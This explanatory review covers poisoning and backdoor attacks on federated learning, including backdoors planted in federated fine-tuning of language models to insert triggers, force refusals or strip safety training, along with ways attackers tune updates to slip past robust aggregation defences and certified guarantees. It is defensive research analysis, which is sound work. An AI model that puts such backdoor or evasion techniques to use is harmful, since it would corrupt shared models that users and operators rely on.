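- **Four attackers, full trigger:** all four use the same complete pattern.
- **Four attackers, split trigger:** each uses one piece, as in DBA.

Comparing the first two shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting. The main runs had 100 clients with unevenly distributed data (a concentration of 0.5), and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Attackers could take part for 200 rounds, then only honest clients trained for another 100. The attackers did not enlarge their updates, and in the runs below the server used plain averaging without a defence.

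| Change | Malicious clients | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding attackers | 4 of 100 instead of 1 | +7.5 to +64.6 points |
| Adding more attackers | 14 of 100 instead of 1 | +48.7 to +83.4 points |
| Splitting, with the pieces close together | 4 of 100 in both cases | −9.6 points |
| Splitting, with the pieces in the four corners | 4 of 100 in both cases | +16.6 points |

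The first row also includes runs in which the attackers took part in all 20 rounds of the attack. The last two rows come from ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset after the 100 honest rounds. Adding attackers helped in every run. Splitting sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with average effects between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the researchers tuned both versions equally. Xie and colleagues had placed the pieces close together, an arrangement in which splitting generally brought little or no benefit.

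Lian and colleagues also recreated a version of the original experiment in which attackers sent enlarged updates one after another, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. All versions of the attack reached a success rate of 90 to 98 per cent. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had attacked once, which matches the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers using the full trigger were 22.8 points above that single attacker, and one attacker who attacked four times was within 6.1 points of those four. DBA's advantage in this setting therefore came from attacking four times, not from splitting the trigger.

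The original image experiments also helped DBA by having all its attackers take part in every round of repeated attacks. If a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, the chance of picking all four attackers in a given round is about 1 in 18,700, so a piece may be missing for many rounds. Some later attacks give clients overlapping pieces so that the others can make up for an absent client.

Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece was typically 86 per cent as effective as the full trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the full trigger. No model needed all four pieces. The attackers had in effect planted several weaker triggers, so someone testing a defence should try each piece as well as the whole pattern. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers on attacks and defences and found none that had done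 this.

The experiments used only small patterns in images and repeated each setting five times. The researchers added the corner layout after seeing their main results, so that finding needs independent confirmation. The effect of adding attackers has much better support because it appeared in every dataset and model where they measured it.

### Making a backdoor last after the attacker leaves

Honest clients keep training after an attacker leaves, and this can erase the backdoor, just as a victim's fine-tuning can. A high success rate during the attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor will work in the finished model. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not measure what happened once only honest clients remained.

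An attacker can try to place the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, so that the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss hardly overlap. In one such attack, Neurotoxin, the attacker estimates which weights matter most for the normal task and avoids changing them.

This may be hard to do well. When Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin, it performed worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they caution that the original may have been better tuned. Overlapping pieces worked better in their tests. After 100 honest rounds, a trigger split into overlapping pieces kept 10 to 14 points more success than one split into separate pieces, and about as much as the full trigger. This comparison used CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients among 100, unevenly distributed data and no defence.

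Some backdoors last even when the attacker takes no special measures to preserve them. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, tested model replacement on two small language models, with the attacker controlling 10 per cent of the clients and poisoning all their data. The backdoor's success rate was still above 95 per cent 200 rounds after the attack ended. One model's accuracy on clean text fell by more than three points when the attack began but gradually recovered, so an operator who looked only at the final accuracy would have missed the drop.

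### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also fine-tune a language model together. Each client usually trains a LoRA adapter on its own conversations or documents and sends only the adapter to the server, which averages it with the others. The same attacks work here, but an attacker can target more kinds of behaviour than in a classifier. A poisoned language model may insult a chosen subject, refuse some users or comply with harmful requests.

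The following experiments all used models with about seven billion weights and ten clients:

| Experiment | Clients with poison | Rounds | Data | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: hostile answers after a trigger | Up to 4 of 10, all malicious | 20 | Slightly uneven (concentration 0.9) | None | 44 to 92 per cent |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu: a chosen answer after a trigger | 10 of 10, all honest, with 10 per cent of their data poisoned | 100 | Even | None | 93 to 99.5 per cent |
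| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*: refusal on chosen topics | 1 of 10, malicious | 30 | 500 examples each from one dataset | None | 59 to 66 per cent |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*: refusal on one political topic | 2 of 10, malicious | 30 | 500 examples each from one dataset | Four, tested separately | 91 to 97 per cent |

The Llama 2 results in the first row depended heavily on the type of trigger. The same attacks succeeded only 7 to 38 per cent of the time on Mistral, so an attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another.

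Some reported success rates don't indicate a backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2 obey harmful requests after a trigger. With one kind of trigger, it obeyed 48 per cent of the time, but it obeyed 44 per cent of the time without the trigger, so the attack had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general. For the hostile answers in the table, the rate without a trigger was at most about 3 per cent, so the trigger clearly caused them.

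The poisoned models may not have worked normally either. Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 256,000 with plain averaging. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse, and guessing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give 32,000. Either the models were badly damaged or the measurement was wrong, so these experiments are weak evidence that a backdoor can go unnoticed in a useful model.

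In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, backdoors were less effective on average when data was uneven, although the paper concludes the opposite. With no defence, the average success rate of five attacks was 56 per cent on very uneven data (a concentration of 0.1) and 66 per cent on evenly distributed data. One attack accounts for most of this gap. Unevenness made little difference to the other four, which averaged 68 per cent on the very uneven data and 70 per cent on the evenly distributed data.

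#### Poison without a malicious client

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied an attacker who never joins the federation but publishes poisoned examples that honest clients download as training data. With 2 per cent of the data poisoned and the poison spread evenly over all ten clients, the backdoor worked more than 70 per cent of the time. The trigger could be an ordinary word that users might type without knowing it was a trigger.

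Averaging helps this attack. Each affected client's update has one part for the normal task and one for the backdoor. The backdoor parts point in a similar direction, so they keep their full size in the average, while random differences between clients partly cancel out. With ten clients and independent differences, these differences shrink to about 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of their original size. The clients therefore reinforce the backdoor without knowing about it.

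The backdoor's success depends heavily on how many clients are affected. With 10 per cent of each affected client's data poisoned, the success rate was below 1 per cent when one client in ten was affected and above 60 per cent when four in ten were. Four such clients hold twice as much poisoned data as ten clients with 2 per cent each, but the backdoor was no more effective with four. One likely reason is that a client soon learns the backdoor from its own examples, and more poisoned examples then barely change its update.

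Zhao, Hu and Liu describe existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but two of the three they tested kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half the clients were affected. All these tests used evenly distributed data, which few real federations have.

#### Refusals and lost safety

An attacker can also misuse a model's safety training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients taught Llama 2 to refuse harmless requests about chosen groups, such as men, gamers or lawyers. The attack needed no trigger beyond a mention of the group. With one malicious client in ten, poisoned data alone made the model refuse 59 per cent of requests about the chosen groups. Altering the loss function, which requires control over the training program, raised this to 66 per cent.

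Refusal is easy to teach because the model already knows how to refuse. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* includes a proof based on the smallest change in a model's output probabilities that produces a given behaviour. If the model now refuses with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability q, the smallest change is

**q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))**

Suppose the attacker wants the model to refuse 90 per cent of the time. If it already refuses 1 per cent of the time, the change in behaviour is about 3.8. Getting the model to give an answer 90 per cent of the time when it now gives that answer once in a million times would take a change of at least 12.1. A smaller change in behaviour should need a smaller change to the weights. In a test with two malicious clients in ten, the updates that taught refusal were closer to the previous shared model than the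 honest updates were. This helps explain why the four defences in the table, which look for abnormal updates, made so little difference.

Other attackers may want the model to refuse less. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, had malicious clients fine-tune Llama 3.1 on harmful conversations. With plain averaging, the model's safety score, given by an automated judge, fell from 75.8 with only honest clients to 20.8 when 20 per cent were malicious, and to 7.7 when half were. Its helpfulness score rose slightly, from 2.72 with only honest clients to 3.34 when half were malicious, so someone testing only helpfulness would have thought training was going well.

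A fall in safety does not prove that anyone attacked the model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, ten honest clients trained Llama 2 for 30 rounds with plain averaging. The model's safety score was 95 when 3 per cent of the clients' data was safety examples, and 38.5 when none was.

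## How well do robust aggregation rules stop poisoned updates?

Model replacement works because plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so even a client with little weight in the average can determine the result. Giving clients different fixed weights does not help. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values.

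Robust aggregation rules treat an update differently depending on its size or how it compares with the others. They stop many crude attacks when clients have similar data, but do much worse when the data differ or the attacker knows the rule.

### Four rules and how many attackers they tolerate

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the main rules in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, which also introduces the FLPoison benchmark. In the formulas below, n clients send updates Δ₁ to Δₙ, and the server combines them into one update, u.

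Norm clipping limits the length, or norm, of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. If the length exceeds a limit M, the server scales the update down to length M. It then takes the mean:

**u = (1 / n) · Σₖ Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)**

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. For weight j, the server sorts the n proposed changes and takes the middle one:

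**uⱼ = median(Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₙⱼ)**

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. The server discards the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest:

**uⱼ = (sum of the n − 2b middle values of Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₙⱼ) / (n − 2b)**

Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one of them. The operator first has to estimate f, the number of attackers. The server then scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours:

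**score(k) = Σᵢ ‖Δₖ − Δᵢ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates Δᵢ closest to Δₖ**

The update with the lowest score becomes u. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

| Rule | Condition | Attackers tolerated among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | None in the formula itself | No fixed number, but f attackers can move the model by at most f · M / 100 per round |
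| Median | Attackers are a minority | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f is at most b | 20, if the server discards 20 values at each end |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 |

For the last three rules, tolerating attackers means only that the result stays reasonably close to the honest updates. That may not be close enough late in training, when honest updates are close to zero. If the honest mean is +0.02 and the rule errs by −0.05, the weight moves the wrong way.

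The operator also rarely knows f, the number of malicious clients, which Krum needs as an input. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) gave Krum the true number in its experiments. Tests of this kind show Krum at its best, since a real operator would have to guess.

### A one-number example

Suppose seven clients propose changes to a single weight. The five honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.04. The two attackers want to push the weight up, and they can send either 10 each or 1.2 each.

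| Rule | Result if both attackers send 10 | Result if both attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.60 | 1.09 |
| Norm clipping with M = 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean with b = 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Krum with f = 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The extreme values badly distort the plain mean but don't help the attackers under the other rules. The modest values are hard to distinguish from honest updates because one honest client also sent 1.2, so they slightly bias the result of every rule. Krum does worst with these values because the attackers' two identical updates and the honest 1.2 are so close together that they get the lowest scores, and it selects a value 0.16 above the honest mean.

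A bias of this size may do little harm in one round, but it can accumulate. If the median is 0.06 too high in each of 100 rounds, the weight could end up 6 too high. Honest clients' updates would normally pull the weight back once it made the model worse on their own data, but a backdoor affects that data much less, so their updates do less to correct it.

Poisoning is even easier to hide in a real update, which may have millions of coordinates. Honest clients' updates differ slightly in every coordinate, so an attacker can shift many weights in a chosen direction while keeping each shift within the normal spread.

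### How much time clipping buys

Norm clipping slows an attacker down by limiting how far each update can move the model. Suppose the server clips each update to a maximum length of 1 and averages ten clients' updates per round. One malicious update can then move the model by at most 1/10 = 0.1, so an attacker who needs to move it a total distance of 2 must submit at least 2 / 0.1 = 20 updates.

How long this takes depends on how often the server picks the attacker. A single malicious client among ten that take part in every round needs at least 20 rounds. If the server instead picks ten of 100 clients at random, that client takes part about once every ten rounds and needs about 200 rounds. An attacker who controls four of the 100 clients needs about 50 rounds. Honest training may undo some of the progress, so the attack could take more rounds than this.

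Lowering M to 0.5 would double all these figures, but it would also shorten honest updates longer than 0.5 and could slow down training. A limit that suits early training may be far too high later, when honest updates are smaller. Raj P V and colleagues describe a method that estimates the limit as training proceeds, instead of using one value for the whole run.

Nobody knows how far an attacker needs to move the model. Some backdoors may require moving it only a short distance, and clipping does not affect an update already shorter than M.

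### Trust scores, clustering and added noise

FLTrust avoids relying on a majority of clients. The server keeps a small, clean dataset and trains on it in each round to produce its own update, Δ₀. It then gives each client a trust score based on the angle between the two updates:

**trust score = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))**

A client whose update points in the same direction as the server's gets a score near 1, and one whose update points the opposite way gets 0. The server scales all updates to the length of its own and averages them in proportion to their scores. If three clients' updates have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 with the server's, their shares of the average are two thirds, one third and zero.

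The dataset has to resemble the clients' data, or the server will discount updates from the wrong clients. A group of hospitals might agree to contribute a few hundred records, but collecting such data partly defeats the purpose of federated learning.

Clustering defences group similar updates and try to identify the honest cluster. Some always split the updates into two clusters and keep the larger one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates when nobody is attacking and keeps the malicious ones when attackers are in the majority. Other methods let the number of clusters vary, but the server still has to decide which clusters to trust.

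Adding random noise to the model can disrupt the small, precise changes that a backdoor depends on, but it can also disrupt what the model learns from honest updates. In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Weak-DP, a defence that combines noise with clipping. Against one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 64 to 16 per cent, but accuracy fell from 88 to 72 per cent. Against the same kind of attack on handwritten digits, the success rate fell only from 88 to 85 per cent.

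FLAME combines all three ideas. It clusters updates by direction, clips the ones it keeps to the median length and adds noise.

### How the rules compare in one benchmark

The developers of these rules usually tested them under different conditions. FLPoison puts 17 defences through the same 15 attacks, with two datasets, two ways of training and two levels of similarity between clients' data. Eight of the attacks mostly try to ruin the model, and the other seven try to make it give a chosen wrong answer. These are the average results on MNIST:

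| Rule | Accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the model | Success rate of attacks with a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Norm clipping | 78 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Median | 73 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Trimmed mean | 59 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Krum | 58 per cent | 29 per cent |
| FLTrust | 92 per cent | 19 per cent |
| FLAME | 77 per cent | 22 per cent |

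Norm clipping helped against the first kind of attack but had almost no effect on the second, and Krum did the reverse. Krum and the trimmed mean were slightly worse than plain averaging at keeping the model accurate, except on CIFAR-10, where both were slightly better. So an operator has to decide which attack matters more before choosing a rule.

FLTrust did best in both columns, but it was also given the most help, with clean data drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. A real operator may not be able to get such data.

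### Why honest outliers look malicious

Most of these rules assume that honest updates resemble each other, which is a weak assumption when clients have different data. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and only three treat a certain rare disease. Those three propose a change of +1 to a weight that helps recognise it, and the other seven propose 0. Taking the mean changes the weight by 0.3, so the model learns something about the disease, but taking the median leaves the weight unchanged however many rounds the hospitals train.

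Three attackers planting a backdoor could send exactly the same updates as three honest clients whose data includes a rare disease. The server receives three updates that differ from the rest, and no one can tell from the updates alone whether the disease or a backdoor trigger caused the difference. A rule strict enough to block the backdoor would also stop the model from learning about the disease.

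Differences between clients also give attackers more room. When honest updates are widely scattered, a malicious one has to be more extreme before it stands out. In FLPoison, uneven data reduced average accuracy on MNIST from 97 to 94 per cent when there was no attack, but by much more under attack. These are the averages for attacks meant to ruin the model, when clients sent an update after each training step:

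| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Norm clipping | 83 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Median | 92 per cent | 52 per cent |
| FLAME | 94 per cent | 55 per cent |
| FLTrust | 95 per cent | 88 per cent |

The median and FLAME lost most of their advantage over plain averaging. The uneven split was also fairly mild, with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, and real clients' data may differ more.

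Strict rules make the model perform worse even when every client is honest. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them without any attack. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 82 per cent accuracy, the trimmed mean 81 per cent, Krum 73 per cent and the median 62 per cent. On a news recommendation task, the median and Krum were only slightly better than guessing. They scored 54 and 53 on a measure where guessing scores 50, while plain averaging scored 65.

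These averages do not show which clients lose the most accuracy, but it is probably those with unusual data, because the rules discard their updates most often. Suppose children make up 5 per cent of a model's patients and its accuracy for them falls from 90 to 60 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, which an operator could easily overlook. The operator could detect the problem by asking each client to test the model on its own data and report the result, although a malicious client could report a false one.

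### EnCAgg and FAROS

Two recent defences try to keep more of the honest outliers. EnCAgg, designed by Zhang and colleagues, requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers, choosing the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It groups nearby updates into clusters. The distance between two of the known honest clients determines how close is close enough.
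3. It keeps the cluster that contains or is closest to the known honest clients. It also holds on to isolated updates for now, because some may come from honest clients with unusual data.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These act as stepping stones, so that isolated honest updates just outside can join it.
5. The server clusters everything again, discards whatever is still outside, and takes an unweighted mean of the real updates that remain. Because the mean is unweighted, a client gains nothing by lying about how many examples it has.

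On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg reached 81 to 82 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, and 80 to 82 per cent when 60 per cent were. With 60 per cent malicious clients, accuracy under the other rules fell to about 20 per cent or less, except that FLTrust withstood one of the three attacks. EnCAgg tolerated a malicious majority because it relied on the known honest clients rather than assuming that most clients were honest.

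EnCAgg's main weakness is that it depends on known honest clients. A hospital federation might trust two of its founding members, but the operator of a phone app would struggle to find clients it could trust. An attacker who took over a trusted client would be in a very strong position. All the attacks in these tests aimed to make the model worse, so the results do not show whether EnCAgg stops backdoors.

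FAROS is a defence against backdoors and needs no known honest clients. Hu and colleagues designed it to exaggerate the differences between updates before comparing them. The server raises the size of each coordinate to a power φ and keeps its sign. With φ = 2, for example, coordinates of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, so the larger is four times the smaller instead of twice. The power changes from round to round:

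**φ = 1 + (φmax − 1) · exp(−k · D)**

D measures how much the updates differ in direction, and k and φmax are fixed settings. φ is high when the updates are very similar, to expose an attacker trying to blend in, and close to 1 when they are widely scattered, so that the server does not exaggerate differences between honest clients. The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates are most like everyone else's, and averages only the updates closest to the centre of that group.

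The tests had 200 clients with uneven data, and the server picked 20 per round. Scope is the earlier defence on which FAROS builds.

| Attack | Dataset | Plain mean | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | CIFAR-10 | 65.2 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Model replacement | Handwritten digits | 95.7 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Edge-case backdoor, with rare inputs as the trigger | CIFAR-10 | 63.7 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
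| Edge-case backdoor, with rare inputs as the trigger | Handwritten digits | 88.4 per cent | 16.1 per cent | 3.8 per cent |

FAROS kept accuracy within about 2.5 percentage points of plain averaging in these tests. But the paper's text and table differ on how often the edge-case backdoor succeeded. For FAROS, the text gives 4.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 per cent on handwritten digits, while the table gives 2.7 and 3.8 per cent. For Scope on digits, the text gives 6.1 per cent and the table gives 16.1 per cent. Both defences clearly beat plain averaging, but FAROS's advantage over Scope may be small.

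EnCAgg and FAROS also rest on opposite assumptions about attackers. For EnCAgg, Zhang and colleagues expect malicious updates to be tightly grouped, because attackers coordinate, and honest ones to be more scattered. For FAROS, Hu and colleagues treat the clients whose updates agree most as most likely to be honest. In the language-model experiments by Chen and colleagues, malicious updates resembled each other more than honest ones did. If that is common, several attackers with the same backdoor could end up in FAROS's trusted core.

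### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can test a poisoned update against a copy of the rule before sending it. Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against such an attacker, who could also see the honest updates. They designed the attack to exploit the information that EnCAgg loses when it reduces each update to two numbers. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy was 95 per cent with EnCAgg and 70 to 76 per cent with the other rules.

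That is encouraging, but the attack did little damage even to plain averaging, which kept an accuracy of 95 per cent with 10 per cent malicious clients. Hu and colleagues were also testing their own defence, FAROS, and did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Outside researchers have been more successful at breaking the older rules. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) presents an attack that defeats Krum, the trimmed mean and two other published defences. The attacker has to control several clients and know which rule the server uses, and the paper describes these requirements as demanding. They are easier to meet if anyone can register fake clients and the operator has published the rule it uses.

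Malicious clients may not need to coordinate. *XFED* (2026) tests an attack in which they act independently, including in a simulation with 10,000 clients where the server picked 1 per cent per round. The attack was very effective against robust rules, and became more effective as the share of malicious clients grew from 1 to 30 per cent.

Every client receives the new model, so an attacker can also see whether their last update had any effect and adjust the next one. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports that an attack using this kind of feedback raised the attack success rate by an average of 47 per cent against nine robust rules. The abstract gives no baseline, so this could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

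Many rules judge each round separately, so an attack can build up slowly over many rounds, as in the one-number example. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites one such attack, PoisonedFL, in which malicious clients push consistently in the same direction across rounds and evade leading defences. A server can respond by keeping a history, as in centred clipping, which limits how far each update may differ from the previous round's result. But in FLPoison, centred clipping raised average accuracy on MNIST only from 62 to 67 per cent under attacks meant to ruin the model.

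Hiding also limits the attacker, because an update that stays close to honest ones can do less damage. In FLPoison's CIFAR-10 tests, average accuracy was 71 per cent without an attack, 50 per cent when malicious clients sent random noise, and 70 per cent under A Little Is Enough, an attack that keeps every coordinate within the normal spread. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 82 to 37 per cent with only 10 per cent malicious clients. FLPoison's developers attribute their weak result to the attack's automatic choice of strength, which they say needs manual tuning. A defence that withstands an untuned attack may therefore fail when the attacker tunes its strength.

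Published tests of federated defences are often too easy. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on these defences. About 30 per cent used only MNIST, on which models are hard to poison even without a defence, and 40 per cent used simplistic attacks.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that covers every attack by up to a certain number of clients, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. One approach is to train several models, have each classify the input, and use the most common answer. FLCert, an early example, divides the clients into groups, and each group trains its own model.

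A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it controls at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the right answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Up to m malicious clients therefore cannot change a correct answer if

**votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2m**

(A tie can need one extra vote, depending on how the system breaks ties.)

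Suppose 20 models classify a handwritten 3, and 14 vote for 3, five for 8 and one for 5, so 3 leads by nine votes. Four malicious clients could switch at most four votes from 3 to 8, and 3 would still win by ten votes to nine. Five could make 8 win by ten to nine, so the guarantee for this image covers up to four malicious clients. The certified accuracy for m malicious clients is the share of test images for which the right answer wins by too many votes for m malicious clients to overturn.

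Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, improved on this by choosing the groups more carefully. FLCert assigns clients effectively at random, so a group may lack some kinds of data. CARVY-FL first estimates what kind of data each client has from its first update, then gives each group as wide a mix as possible. The researchers tested both methods on MNIST with 100 clients, each of which had 50 images of only two digits:

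| Certified accuracy | FLCert | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| With no malicious clients | 89.7 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| Above 80 per cent | Up to 2 malicious clients | Up to 5 |
| Above 60 per cent | Up to 3 | Up to 9 |
| Above 20 per cent | Up to 5 | Up to 9 |

CARVY-FL's guarantee is a real improvement on a single shared model, whose certified accuracy was close to zero with even one malicious client. But if an operator wants at least 80 per cent accuracy, the guarantee holds only when no more than 5 per cent of clients are malicious, even on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. With 20 groups, no voting system of this kind can guarantee anything against more than ten malicious clients, because the gap can never exceed 20 votes. More groups would raise that limit, but each model would learn from fewer clients, and in this test each model already had only about 250 training images.

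CARVY-FL's way of grouping clients also weakens its guarantee. The proof assumes that a malicious client affects only one group, but the server forms the groups from the clients' own updates. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate an update to influence where the server places it. This could also change the membership of other groups, which the certified figures do not account for. FLCert does not have this problem because its grouping does not depend on the updates.

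If more clients are malicious than the certified number, the defence may still work, but this is not guaranteed. In tests with a real backdoor attack, the attack succeeded less often against CARVY-FL than against FLCert when six or eight clients were malicious, but sometimes more often when there were ten or more. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) reports that another attack had a large impact on FLCert when 10 per cent of the clients were malicious.

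Another certified defence, CRFL, clips the model's weights and adds noise to them, and its proof covers backdoors only up to a certain strength. In FLPoison's tests on MNIST, attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong answer succeeded 76 per cent of the time against CRFL, compared with 77 per cent against plain averaging. The attacks were probably stronger than the proof covers, so the results don't contradict it, but CRFL gave almost no protection against them despite being certified.

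## How serious is federated poisoning in real deployments, where updates are hidden from the server?

An attacker probably couldn't control enough phones to ruin the shared model of an app with hundreds of millions of users, as long as the server limits the size of updates. Backdoors are harder to rule out. One dishonest member of a ten-hospital federation also has far more influence than any single phone. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations. Some federations hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy, which stops most robust aggregation rules from working.

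### Phones compared with hospitals and banks

Google has used federated learning to suggest the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple to improve Siri's speech recognition, and the Chinese bank WeBank to predict credit risk. Researchers call a federation of phones or similar devices "cross-device" and a federation of organisations "cross-silo". Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe typical sizes for each:

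| | Phones | Hospitals or banks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | A small fraction, up to about 5,000 | All of them |
| Who can join | Usually anyone who installs the app | Organisations that sign a contract |
| Possible identity checks | Automated checks of the device and app | Contracts, named staff and digital certificates |

If the server picks n clients at random from a large population and a share p of them are malicious, the chance of picking at least one is

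**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1 per cent of clients are malicious and each round samples ten, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, about 96 would include an attacker. Most of those would include only one, who would have a tenth of the total weight in that round although attackers make up only 1 per cent of clients.

| Malicious share | 10 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
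|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 39 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 39 per cent |

Training rounds with many clients include attackers more often but give each one less weight. If the server clips updates, one attacker among 5,000 clients can move the model by only 1/5,000 of the clipping limit. If the server averages updates without clipping them, the attacker can make up for the lower weight by sending an update 5,000 times larger.

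Client sampling offers no protection in a federation of ten hospitals, because a dishonest hospital takes part in every round with about a tenth of the weight in the average. The hospitals have to rely on knowing who their partners are.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on poisoning had exaggerated the danger. For the leading attacks, researchers had assumed that up to 25 per cent of clients were malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar's team considered 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for altered updates, which require control of the phone's software.

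Out of a billion phones, 0.01 per cent is still 100,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a price of $25 per phone, so buying them would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. They point out that someone with this much control could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud. But their limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a real system but also had an interest in the answer.

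They tested attacks meant to ruin the model on three datasets: CIFAR-10, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and shopping records (Purchase). With plain averaging, the model's accuracy was:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients | Altered updates from 0.01 per cent of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 per cent | 81.4 per cent | 73.4 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 per cent | 85.1 per cent | 82.9 per cent |
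| Purchase | 85.4 per cent | 85.3 per cent | 76.4 per cent |

The paper reports inconsistent losses for FEMNIST. Its introduction gives the figures above, but a later section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for altered updates.

Models defended with norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean did better, losing less than one point of accuracy in most tests, even with 1 per cent of clients malicious. Limiting how many examples each client could contribute also worked well against data poisoning. For banks and hospitals, the researchers found that data poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging. They considered attacks that alter updates impractical there, because an attacker would have to break into an organisation and stay inside.

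These results are good evidence that clipping resists poisoning, but weaker evidence that plain averaging does. The researchers recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined later could still score well. They also picked only 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients includes an attacker, compared with about two in five rounds of 5,000. The researchers found that altered updates did more damage to plain averaging when rounds were larger.

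The study also did not test backdoors. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model even when the server uses a leading defence. A model whose overall accuracy is hard to degrade can therefore still be vulnerable to backdoors.

### Fake clients change the cost

The low limits depend on the operator keeping out fake clients. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that when every client has equal influence, an attacker with enough fake identities can outweigh any number of honest clients.

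In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr compared the cost of fake and compromised clients in a federation of internet-connected devices such as traffic cameras. They assumed that an attacker could rent a hacked device for $1, but only one device in 100 would have the target app and useful data. A compromised client would therefore cost $100 and a fake one $1. A mixed attack uses data from a few compromised clients to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

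They tested this on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 honest clients and the median as the aggregation rule. When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, the results were:

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8 per cent |
| 5 compromised and 244 fake | $500 | 11.5 per cent |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6 per cent |

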